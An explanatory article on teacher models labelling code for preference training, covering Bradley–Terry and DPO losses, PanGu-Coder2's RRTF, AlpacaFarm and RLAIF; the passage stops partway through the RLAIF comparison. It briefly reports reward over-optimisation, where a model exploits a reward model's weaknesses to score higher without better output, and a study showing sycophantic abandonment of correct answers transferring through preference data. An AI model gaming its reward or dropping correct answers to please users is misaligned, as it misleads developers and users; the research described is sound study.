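# Teacher models as simulated annotators: how reliable are AI-made rankings of code?

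## How a model learns from rankings, and where a teacher replaces the annotator

Developers train code-writing language models in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then to follow instructions by imitating worked examples. In a later stage, developers sample several answers to one request, collect judgements about which are better, and adjust the model to write more answers like those. When people supply the judgements, this stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A record that one answer was judged better than another is called a preference label.

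Human annotators are slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model, usually a stronger one, judge the code instead. This model is called the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. The teacher's preference labels and ratings are called AI feedback, and using them for reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A teacher's labels go into the same training procedure as human labels, and that procedure determines which labeling errors matter.

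### Four programs and six labels

Suppose the request is to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The developers sample four programs from the code model. Program A removes duplicates, sorts the list and returns the second number from the top, in one line. Program B gets the same result with a twelve-line loop. Program C sorts without removing duplicates, so for the list 5, 5, 3 it returns 5 instead of 3. Program D returns the largest number. An annotator reads all four and ranks them A, B, C, D.

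That ranking contains six preference labels: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. A ranking of n answers gives n(n−1)/2 pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily. In the example above, each program appears in three of the six. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model trained on them overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses.

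The reward model learns from the pairs to give any program a score. Developers usually make one from a copy of a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Training pushes the preferred program's score in each pair above the other's.

In the last step, the code model writes new programs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring programs more likely. Nobody ranks these new programs, so their scores are based on the six labels and those from thousands of other requests. The scores are trustworthy only for programs that resemble the ranked ones, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the code model moves away from its starting version. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. *Reinforcement Learning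 from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that without the penalty, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and score higher without writing better programs.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn pairs into scores, developers normally use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two programs, then

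P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded outcome:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model currently scores program A at 1.2 and program B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that A beats B is 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the label is "A over B", and 1.17 if an annotator mistakenly recorded "B over A". The right label widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.31 (one minus 0.69), while the reversed label narrows it with a gradient of size 0.69. So on this pair, which the reward model already orders correctly, a wrong label has more than twice the effect of a right one.

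The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the label equally well, so a reward score has meaning only in comparison with another score for the same request. Liu and colleagues also show that when the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, the fitting is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Labelling errors that fall at random, favouring no kind of program, are label noise and mostly make the scores less precise. But if the labels consistently favour longer programs, length predicts the label, and the regression gives it a positive weight. Because this error is systematic, a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of the same biased weight.

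### Direct preference optimisation

A developer can also skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the code model on the pairs themselves. Their method, DPO, has this loss for a request x with preferred program y_w and rejected program y_l:

loss = −log sigmoid( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

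Here π is the probability that the code model being trained gives to a program, π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from the start of training gives to it, and β sets how closely the trained model must stay to that copy. Each log-ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered the program's probability.

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with each program's reward written in terms of its log-ratio. RLHF maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence from the frozen copy. The exact solution multiplies the copy's probability for each program by e^(r/β), where r is the program's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for r gives β times the program's log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the request. Both programs in a pair answer the same request, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

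At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that later program A has become about seven times as likely as it was (a log-ratio of 2) and program B about a twentieth as likely (a log-ratio of −3). With β at 0.1, the number inside the sigmoid is 0.5, the probability is 0.62 and the loss has fallen to 0.47. The updates are largest for pairs the model still orders wrongly.

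The loss depends only on the gap, so training can make both answers less likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision in September 2026, notes that this often happens, with the rejected answer's probability dropping further, and that the practical consequences are poorly understood. Lambert interprets the comparisons as showing that reinforcement learning with a reward model performs slightly better than DPO, and says DPO is still widely used because it is much simpler to run. Most of the popular DPO datasets are now labeled by a model.

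### What changes when a teacher does the ranking

When a teacher model replaces the annotator, most of the procedure stays the same. The code model still samples four programs, the ranking still splits into six pairs, and the loss is unchanged. But the Bradley–Terry formula now gives the probability that the teacher would prefer one program to another. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, point out that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation, which means training one model to copy another's behaviour. The reward model learns to imitate the teacher's judgement, including its mistakes.

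Labels from a teacher model are much cheaper than labels from people. Lambert puts a human preference label at about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a label from a model such as GPT-4o at less than a cent. Code is relatively expensive for people to label. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) timed 18 developers comparing pairs of programs, who took an average of 7.8 minutes per pair. With three developers on each pair, that came to $6.10 at California's minimum wage, so professional time would cost more. The largest open model they used, Llama-3.1-405B, cost about a hundredth as much. For general questions, *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 labelled a prompt with nine answers, or 36 pairs, for ¥0.32, while three human annotators cost ¥6.30 for a single pair.

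Teachers and human annotators also make different kinds of errors. Human annotators disagree with one another; those of Ouyang and colleagues agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness and some from differences in taste, and adding annotators averages much of it out. A single teacher labels the whole dataset, so its biases affect labels throughout. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI labels are low in noise and high in bias. This isn't a measurement, and developers who read code without running it surely share some blind spots, but bias is the right thing to worry about with a teacher. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes two such biases in model judges: position bias, which favours an answer for its place in the prompt, and self-preference,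 which favours the judge's own answers beyond their merit.

A teacher can also be too weak for the task. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5's basic labels were right on only 55.55% of mathematics comparisons, and a multi-stage labelling procedure raised that to 80.0%. Current teachers are far more capable than GPT-3.5, but the reliability of their rankings still depends on how well they understand the task. A teacher that cannot tell whether program C handles duplicates has no sound basis for ranking it below program B.

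### Ways to get a label from a teacher

A developer can collect a teacher's judgments in several formats, which differ in how much they cost and in how easily the judgments can contradict each other. In the table below, an order swap means showing the teacher the same two programs again in reverse order to see whether the verdict changes.

| Format | Calls for four programs | How it can contradict itself |
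|---|---|---|
| Choice between two programs | 6, or 12 with order swaps | Choices can form a cycle, or flip with the order |
| Ranking of all programs at once | 1 | Never within one ranking; a rerun with the programs shuffled can differ |
| Rating of each program alone | 4 | No cycles; the same program can get different ratings on different runs |
| Probability of an output token | As for the choice or rating it comes from | The two orders can give different probabilities |

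Pairwise choice produces labels in the form the loss uses, but the number of calls grows with the square of the number of programs. Nine programs take 36 calls, or 72 with order swaps. The characteristic failure of this method is the cycle. If a teacher ranks A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can satisfy all three labels. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three programs equal scores, so the three calls provide no information about their order.

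Ranking all the programs together needs only one call and rules out cycles, but one mistake can make several labels wrong. A teacher that wrongly moves program D from last place to first reverses three of the six labels, so six labels from one ranking are weaker evidence than six from separate comparisons. The prompt also has to hold every program, which is a problem when the programs are long.

Rating each program separately, for example from 1 to 5, takes one call per program and avoids order effects because the teacher sees only one program at a time. However, coarse scales produce ties, which yield no preference label. Ratings also show how far apart two answers are. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), an early dataset of AI ratings, the loss uses the gap between two ratings as a margin, subtracting it from the difference between the reward model's scores before applying the sigmoid. With a margin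 of 0.5, the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 from the earlier example give a loss of 0.55 instead of 0.37, so training keeps pushing the two apart. Meta used such a margin for Llama 2 and, according to Lambert, dropped it for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank at larger scale.

The last format uses the teacher's confidence as the label. Lee and colleagues asked a model which of two answers was better, took the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescaled them to sum to one. They did this with the answers in both orders and averaged the results. If a teacher gives program A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.5 when A comes second, the label becomes 0.65. A reward model can train directly on that fraction, and its loss is lowest when the score gap is about 0.62, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry probability of 0.65. An uncertain verdict therefore produces a small gap,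 whereas a plain "A" label would keep pushing the gap wider. Token probabilities can also make ratings more precise. If a teacher puts 60% of its probability on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the rating becomes 7.4, and with fractional ratings like this, ties are rare.

Reading one token is also the cheapest kind of call, provided the teacher's supplier exposes token probabilities. Lambert describes it as an earlier practice that most work has since replaced with judges that write out their reasoning before choosing. Lee and colleagues combined the two by having the model write a rationale before they read the probabilities. For code, the evidence that written reasoning helps is mixed. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues trained small judges of both kinds and compared them in 16 matched settings. The one-token judges did better on correctness in nine settings, while the judges that wrote an explanation had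 the higher average over correctness, efficiency and security in 13.

### Three standards for a good label

A teacher's labels can be "reliable" in three different senses, and programs B and C show how labels can be reliable in one sense but not in another. Suppose a hurried human annotator prefers C to B because C is shorter, and the teacher does the same.

By the standard of agreement with people, the teacher's label is correct. Lee and colleagues use this standard when they count the share of AI labels that match the human ones. It suits qualities such as readability, where readers are the only authority. Because people disagree among themselves, the highest agreement a teacher can reach is well below 100%. A reward model that Ouyang and colleagues trained on human labels predicted the choices of its own annotators 72.4% of the time and those of annotators it had not learned from 69.6%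 of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which the annotators agreed with each other. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) contains an early warning that evaluating a model with the same people who supplied its training labels shows that it has learned to please them, but not whether their judgements capture what matters.

The label is wrong when judged against a measured property, as one test on the list 5, 5, 3 shows. Code is unusual in that it can be checked this way. CodePrefBench, a benchmark by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, sets its correctness labels by running tests, its efficiency labels by counting processor instructions, and its security labels with a static analyser, a program that inspects code for known weaknesses without running it. Labels set this way are measured labels. They are only as good as the tests behind them, and running arbitrary code can require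 particular hardware and software versions. They also don't cover every property, since no test can decide whether A or B is more readable.

The remaining standard is the quality of the student. A developer trains one model on the teacher's labels and another on human labels, then has people or tests compare what the two models write. This comes closest to what a developer wants to know, and it allows for the possibility that some label errors do no harm in training. It is also the slowest, most expensive and hardest check to interpret. As Pan and colleagues observe, the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the effects of the algorithm, the selection of data and the way the model samples its answers, so a weak student does not prove that the labels were bad.

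### Accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Labels on pairs are usually scored by accuracy, the share that match a reference, which can be a person's choice or a test result. With two options and no ties, coin-flipping scores 50%, so an accuracy of 75% is halfway between guessing and perfection. Small differences near 50% mean little. On the 660 correctness pairs in CodePrefBench, four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters scored between 48.5% and 52.4% before any special training. With that many pairs, chance can move a coin-flipper's score by up to about four points either way, so none of the four showed a detectable ability to pick the correct program. CodePrefBench gives half credit for ties, so a judge that calls every pair a tie also scores 50%.

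Accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested. For summaries, Lee and colleagues kept only comparisons the human annotator was highly confident about. For their human-preference set, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues started from 309 programming tasks and kept the 145 pairs on which three annotators did not conflict. Both choices make the human labels more reliable, but they also remove the close calls, where a teacher is most likely to be wrong, so the measured accuracy is probably higher than it would be in everyday use.

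Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck when the chance level is something other than 50%:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each gave verdicts at their usual rates without looking at the code. Suppose a developer and a teacher each mark programs as acceptable or not, and each accepts 90% of them. They would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17, which is poor. For pairwise choices in shuffled order, with no ties, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one, so 75% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.5.

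Accuracy and kappa don't show whether a teacher's errors favor one kind of program. Suppose two teachers each contradict the tests on 25 pairs out of 100, but one makes its mistakes at random while the other picks the longer program in all 25. Both have an accuracy of 75% and a kappa of 0.5, but a reward model trained on the second teacher's labels will learn to give longer programs higher scores.

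## PanGu-Coder2: ranking code by tests and by who wrote it

Labels can be biased toward one kind of program on purpose as well as by mistake. In *PanGu-Coder2*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ranked programs by their test results and put the teacher's program above the student's when the two did equally well. They called the method RRTF (Rank Responses to align Test and Teacher Feedback).

Earlier reinforcement-learning systems for code ran tests during training, which is slow, and used algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that are hard to run on large models. RRTF does all its sampling and testing before training. It adapts *RRHF*, a method for chat models that Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) published. For each request, RRHF collects several answers from any source, ranks them by human preference or a reward model's scores, and trains the model to give the better ones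 a higher probability. It keeps one or two models in memory during training, while PPO keeps four. In naming RRTF, Shen and colleagues replaced the H for "human" with a T for tests and teachers.

### How RRTF ranks a pair

The team began with a public set of about 20,000 programming exercises and had a language model rewrite them into harder ones, a technique called Evol-Instruct. That gave 100,000 problems with answers, which the team cut to 68,000 using hand-written rules. The student and the teachers wrote programs for these problems at several levels of randomness. Shen and colleagues do not name the teachers.

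They then ran every program and sorted the results into four outcomes, from worst to best: compile error, runtime error, some tests passed, all tests passed. If the teacher's program had the better outcome, it ranked higher. It also ranked higher in a tie, because the team wanted the student to learn from the teacher. If the student's program had the better outcome, they dropped the item.

| Teacher's program | Student's program | Result under RRTF |
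|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests | Passes some | Teacher's program preferred |
| Passes all tests | Passes all tests | Teacher's program preferred |
| Passes 1 test of 10 | Passes 9 tests of 10 | Teacher's program preferred |
| Runtime error | Passes some | Item dropped |

RRTF ranks the teacher's program higher in every pair it keeps. Each program has four possible outcomes, which makes sixteen combinations. The teacher does better in six and the two tie in four. RRTF drops the six in which the student does better, so no pair can teach the student that its own program was better. The tests decide which pairs stay in the dataset and how much each one counts, but they never decide which program a label favours.

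When two programs tie, the label records only which model wrote each one. Two programs that pass every test may still differ in speed or readability, and the student's may well be better. Ties in the third row of the table are a bigger problem. "Some tests passed" covers everything from one test to all but one, so the label can favor the program that passed fewer tests. Shen and colleagues don't report how many of their pairs were ties, so we can't tell how much of the ranking came from tests and how much from authorship.

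In the procedure PanGu-Coder2 describes, the teacher writes programs, and a fixed rule favours them. No teacher reads two programs and compares them.

### The ranking loss and the imitation loss

Training compares how probable the student finds each program. Long programs have low total probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so RRTF, like RRHF, divides by length:

p = (sum of the log-probabilities of the program's tokens) / (number of tokens).

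With r for the score each program got in the ranking step, the loss for one pair is

ranking loss = (r_teacher − r_student) × max(0, p_student − p_teacher).

This is zero if the student already finds the teacher's program more probable per token. Otherwise it grows with the difference in probability and with the difference in score. RRHF has the same loss without the score difference in front. RRTF then adds the ordinary loss for imitating the teacher's program:

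imitation loss = −(sum of the log-probabilities of the teacher's tokens).

Suppose that, for the earlier request for the second-largest number in a list, the teacher wrote program A, which passes all tests, and the student wrote program C, which fails on lists with duplicates. Shen and colleagues don't publish their scores, so these are illustrative: 3 for passing all tests, 2 for passing some, 1 for a runtime error and 0 for a compile error. If A has 40 tokens and a total log-probability of −32, and C has 30 tokens and a total of −12, then p is −0.8 for A and −0.4 for C, and the ranking loss is (3 − 2) × 0.4 = 0.4. If the student's program had failed to compile, with the same probabilities, the loss would be (3 − 0) × 0.4 = 1.2.

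If the student's program had also passed every test, the loss would depend on the bonus added to the teacher's score in a tie. A bonus of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.2. With no bonus, the loss is zero and the pair only trains the student to imitate the teacher. The paper doesn't state the size of the bonus, which determines how strongly authorship alone influences the student.

The imitation loss in this example is 32 as the formula is written, or 0.8 if averaged over tokens, which is often how training code computes it. Both losses make the teacher's program more probable, but only the ranking loss makes the student's program less probable. The ranking loss stops having an effect once the two programs are equally probable, while the imitation loss keeps raising the probability of the teacher's program.

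RRHF itself is less one-sided. Its imitation loss applies to whichever answer scored highest, and that can be one the student wrote.

### Results, and whether ranking produced them

Shen and colleagues made PanGu-Coder2 by training StarCoder, an open code model with 15 billion parameters, for six passes over the data. They compared it with the original StarCoder and with WizardCoder, a model of the same size trained by plain imitation on Evol-Instruct data. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks; CoderEval, which has 230 functions from real Python projects; and a LeetCode set of 300 contest problems published after StarCoder's training data ended. Each model got one attempt per problem.

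| Benchmark | StarCoder | WizardCoder | PanGu-Coder2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 32.93% | 59.80% | 62.20% |
| CoderEval | 37.82% | 33.48% | 38.26% |
| LeetCode, problems solved | 33 | 58 | 72 |

These were the best results for an open code model in mid-2023, but they are now only of historical interest. PanGu-Coder2 beat StarCoder by nearly 30 points on HumanEval, but on CoderEval it solved only one more function, 88 instead of 87. It solved only four more HumanEval problems than WizardCoder.

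The paper doesn't separate the effect of ranking from that of imitating the teacher. Doing so would require a second model trained on the same data without the ranking loss, and Shen and colleagues report none. WizardCoder is the closest thing to a control, but it was trained on different data, and data had a large effect. PanGu-Coder2's HumanEval score rose from 51.22% with 18,000 training items to 62.20% with 68,000, a much larger difference than its lead over WizardCoder.

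Yuan and colleagues did run this test for RRHF, on conversations. Their starting model had an average reward of −1.18. Training with both losses raised it to −1.03, and training without the ranking loss raised it only to −1.14, so ranking accounted for most of the gain. However, the reward model that measured the gain had also supplied the rankings. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) reports that adding the same loss to imitation training cut accuracy on mathematics problems by 14.8%, possibly because the loss pushes down lower-ranked answers without constraint.

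Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest modern test of RRTF's pairing in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. They trained students of 7 to 72 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4o's code, then used DPO on pairs in which the preferred program was GPT-4o's. Unlike Shen and colleagues, they allowed no ties, so every preferred program had passed its tests and every rejected one had failed at least one. In all 18 configurations they tried, using a smaller model's failures as the rejected programs trained a better student than using the student's own. For the 14-billion-parameter student, replacing its own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter model raised the share of correct programs from 59.73% to 63.28%.

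They also ran the controls that PanGu-Coder2 lacks. When they replaced the rejected programs with random gibberish, the three larger students did about as well as with further imitation alone. Real failed programs worked better than gibberish, even when paired with the wrong problems. So the rejected programs do add something to imitation, but part of that benefit doesn't depend on whether one program solves the problem better than the other.

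A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the labels behind it are correct. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model on pairs of mathematics answers that ranked a wrong answer above a right one, and the model still improved slightly. Across all four combinations of right and wrong answers, scores rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, with the highest score coming from pairs that ranked a right answer above a wrong one.

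### What a student learns from authorship

RRTF used authorship to break ties. Later researchers built whole datasets on it, with some good results. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from two models of the same family and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. GPT-4o's judgments of the same pairs matched 80.5% of these labels. A student trained on the authorship labels averaged 63.4 on eleven benchmarks, and one trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, both up from 57.2. Most of that gain came from benchmarks that don't test code. Both students scored slightly lower than before on HumanEval and slightly higher on a version with stricter tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes combining authorship pairs with GPT-judged pairs because the two improved different skills.

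How often the label is right depends on the task. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), size-based labels matched known correct answers on 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs from agent tasks, but on only about 66% to 67% of pairs from reasoning tasks. These figures cover only the 18% to 24% of pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. In most pairs, both were wrong. If RRTF's data were similar, ties were common.

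The trouble with authorship is that it brings everything else about the author with it. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derived how well a single feature of style predicts the label when one model writes all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones:

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |p_chosen − p_rejected|,

where each p is how often that model's answers have the feature. Suppose the teacher comments 90% of its programs and the student 30%. Then a reader who looks only for comments can guess the label 80% of the time, without checking whether either program works. As with any systematic error, more data does not help.

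In Curci and colleagues' experiments, the preferred answer was the longer one in about 82% of pairs from two Qwen3 models. Students trained on such pairs did worse than students trained on answers from many models ranked by a judge. For one small model, the average change was −0.14 points instead of +4.80. This doesn't necessarily contradict Geng and colleagues, who changed only the labels. Curci and colleagues also changed who wrote the answers, so the missing judge can't explain the whole gap. When they drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, three of four students scored higher on average than with two models, but well below the results with judged data. RRTF falls somewhere between the two-model and nine-model setups, since it may have had several teachers but used a single student to write every rejected program.

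Traits that the tests don't measure can pass to the student in the same way. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Their student did so about 12% of the time before preference training. Training on pairs that always preferred Qwen3-32B, a model prone to this, over the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B raised the rate to 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. The data contained no overt examples of the behaviour. Imitating the preferred answers alone had less than half the effect of preference training, so most of the effect came from the comparison. The experiment used general chat data, and nobody has repeated it on RRTF's pairs, but RRTF's ranking loss compares teacher and student answers in the same way.

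### A teacher that judges programs it did not write

A developer can avoid all this by having the student write both programs and the teacher only compare them. Dutta, Mahinder and colleagues at Apple did this in *Applying RLAIF for Code Generation with API-usage in Lightweight LLMs* (2024), for Python scripts that load and run AI models from the Hugging Face library. Running thousands of these scripts to label them would have required repeatedly downloading large models, which was impractical, so they used a teacher's opinion instead.

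Their student was GPT-2-large, a model with 780 million parameters, which they first trained on the Gorilla dataset of instructions and matching scripts. For each instruction it then wrote two scripts under different sampling settings. GPT-3.5 answered eight yes/no questions about each one:

- whether the code is functional
- whether it imports everything it needs
- whether it uses the correct functions
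- whether it is free of bugs
- whether it is sufficient for the task
- whether its indentation is correct
- whether its quotation marks are correct
- whether it uses duplicate parameters in a function

Each script's score was its share of "yes" answers, and the scores determined which script to accept and which to reject. A reward model was trained on these labels and then used to train the student with PPO.

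Because the same student wrote both scripts, authorship can't predict the label, and GPT-3.5 never judged a script of its own. Self-preference, which other researchers have measured directly, could affect the labels only if GPT-3.5 gave higher scores to scripts that resemble its own. The scoring has other weaknesses. It gives correct quotation marks as much weight as doing the task, and it counts a "yes" to the last question in the script's favour, although that answer describes a fault. With only nine possible scores, ties must also have been common, and Dutta and colleagues do not explain how they settled them.

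The share of the student's scripts that ran successfully rose from 23.4% to 27.9%, on a test set of roughly 900. A model with nine times as many parameters scored 26.9%. The correctness of the API calls, judged by comparing code structure with a reference answer, rose only from 72.96% to 73.62%. So the labels mainly helped scripts run, which fits a list of questions largely about imports, syntax and bugs.

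The gain shows that a student can benefit from the judgments of even a teacher as weak as GPT-3.5, but not how many of those judgments were right. Dutta and colleagues built a pipeline that could run the scripts, but they used it to evaluate the finished models and did not report how often the script GPT-3.5 preferred was the one that ran.

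## AlpacaFarm and RLAIF: simulated annotators compared with people

The best-known experiments comparing student models trained on AI labels with those trained on human labels used chat and summaries instead of code. They grew out of a project to make chat assistants less harmful.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a reward model partly on a language model's choices. They began with an assistant trained only to be helpful. They had it criticise and rewrite its answers to harmful requests, following a list of about ten principles, and trained a model to imitate the rewritten answers. That model then wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. They trained a single reward model on these choices, which served as labels for harmlessness, and on people's labels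 for helpfulness.

The team first checked whether models could judge such pairs, using 438 comparisons that the researchers had written and ranked. Larger models did much better when they reasoned in writing before choosing. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the one trained on AI labels less harmful than those trained on human labels. But the AI and human labels also followed different standards. The crowdworkers who supplied the earlier human labels had rewarded evasive answers, whereas those who compared the finished assistants were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This put the assistants trained on human labels at a disadvantage unrelated to whether a person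 or a model did the labelling.

### AlpacaFarm's 13 annotators

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) collected human and simulated labels for the same kind of data in *AlpacaFarm*. They wanted a cheap substitute for crowdworkers so that researchers could compare training methods without buying new labels each time. For this, the simulated labels had to be as inconsistent as human ones.

AlpacaFarm used a pool of 13 simulated annotators, each a pairing of a model with a prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in their worked examples, their output format and the number of pairs per call. One prompt instructed GPT-4 to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. ChatGPT often did not pick an answer, so the team lowered the probability of words such as "Neither". They also shuffled the order of the answers because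 the simulated annotators tended to favour the first.

For training, the AlpacaFarm team flipped 25% of the labels at random by replacing half of all labels with coin tosses, which come out wrong half the time. They had to pay for only the other half, which cut the price of a thousand training labels from $12 to $6. Crowdworkers cost $300 for the same number. The paper puts the saving over crowdworkers at 45 times in one place and 50 times in another.

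The pool's unflipped labels matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs. A further crowdworker matched it on 66%, and the best single GPT-4 prompt on 68%. The simulated annotators therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but agreement was low in both cases, since 65% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30. The 65% may be slightly too high, because the team had removed one crowdworker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time.

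Some of the agreement came from a shared preference for longer answers and lists. Crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators chose it 64% of the time. For answers containing lists, the rates were 69% and 63%. If both groups overrate length, comparing their labels won't reveal the error.

Dubois and colleagues also took measurements that bear on Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisier and AI labels more biased. A single human label differed from the majority of three others on about 35% of pairs, while a GPT-4 annotator at its least random setting differed from its own majority on 10%, which supports the claim about noise. To measure bias, they compared majority votes, and one of their best GPT-4 annotators differed from the human majority on 33% of pairs. But this measure sets human bias to zero by definition, so it can't show that people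 are less biased.

### Why random and systematic errors differ

Let p be the true probability that an annotator prefers program A to program B, and suppose that a fraction e of the labels flip at random. The record shows "A over B" if the annotator prefers A and the label stays put, or prefers B and the label flips:

observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

At AlpacaFarm's flip rate of 0.25, a true preference of 0.8 becomes 0.65. A tie stays at 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides shows why the order survives:

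observed preference − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5).

Random flips shrink every preference towards a tie by the same factor, here one half. They can't reverse a preference unless e exceeds 0.5.

Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers a preference of 0.8 to 0.65, which shrinks the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model from 1.39 to 0.62. The observed preference can never exceed 0.75, so even a perfect program and a useless one end up only 1.10 apart. The developer also needs about four times as many labels to detect a slight preference with the same confidence, because the flips halve its distance from a tie.

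Errors that depend on length can change which program wins, even when they are less common than random errors. Program A is the one-line solution from the earlier example, B is the twelve-line loop, and 60% of developers prefer A. If a teacher flips 25% of the labels at random, A's share falls to 55% and A still wins. A second teacher errs only in favor of the longer program, giving B a quarter of the labels that should go to A. A's share then falls to 45% (0.6 × 0.75), so B wins, although this teacher gets only 15% of its labels wrong.

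More labels make this worse. With 100 labels, the 45% has a margin of error of about ten points, so a developer would still have some doubt about which program is better. With 10,000, the margin is about one point, and the developer would feel sure of the wrong answer.

Shuffling the order of the answers can turn some systematic errors into random ones. If a teacher favours whichever program comes first, putting each program first half the time spreads the errors evenly between them. Shuffling doesn't remove a preference for longer programs, because a program's length is the same in either position.

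### Training too hard against the reward

Dubois and colleagues added the flips to reproduce over-optimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse. They trained students with PPO and also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With human labels, the students improved and then declined as optimisation continued, and the noisy simulated labels gave the same pattern. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, the students did not decline, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the results with human labels.

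Flipping preference labels mattered more than varying the annotators. AlpacaFarm tested flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the lowest that produced a decline.

This is consistent with the derivation, which describes the average over many labels. AlpacaFarm had about 10,000 pairs. With so few, randomly flipped labels leave errors in the reward model, and the harder a developer optimises the student against that model, the more likely the student is to produce answers the reward model overrates.

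The steady improvement with GPT-4's labels is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 also judged the students in that experiment. If it overrated long answers when labelling, it would also overrate them when judging, which would hide the decline. People judged the students less favourably. The table shows how often they preferred each student to Davinci003.

| Training after imitation | Source of labels | Preferred by people |
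|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44% |
| PPO | Pool of 13, with flips | 43% |
| PPO | One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| PPO | Crowdworkers | 55% |

A student trained on the most realistic simulation of human labels did no better than the starting model. A student trained on GPT-4's consistent labels gained about half as much as one trained on human labels. The five-point gap between the GPT-4-label and human-label students is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

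AlpacaFarm did better at its intended purpose, choosing between training methods. Its simulated ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, or 0.94 counting only the models that the team trained. A developer could use such labels to choose an algorithm but still want better labels for the final model.

### RLAIF against RLHF

AlpacaFarm found a gap in favour of human labels, but Lee and colleagues found almost none. Their teacher was PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, and their students and reward models started from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. They used existing human preference datasets for summarising Reddit posts, helpful chat and harmless chat. For each task they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the teacher's labels for the same data.

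RLAIF averaged the teacher's probabilities over both orders of the two answers because PaLM 2 L chose the same position on 18% of pairs when the answers were swapped, and PaLM 2 XS did so on 56%. When a teacher picks whichever answer is shown first in both orders, the average moves towards a tie, so the reward model learns little from the pair but isn't misled by it.

Human raters then ranked the students' answers without knowing the labels behind them, with three raters for each item.

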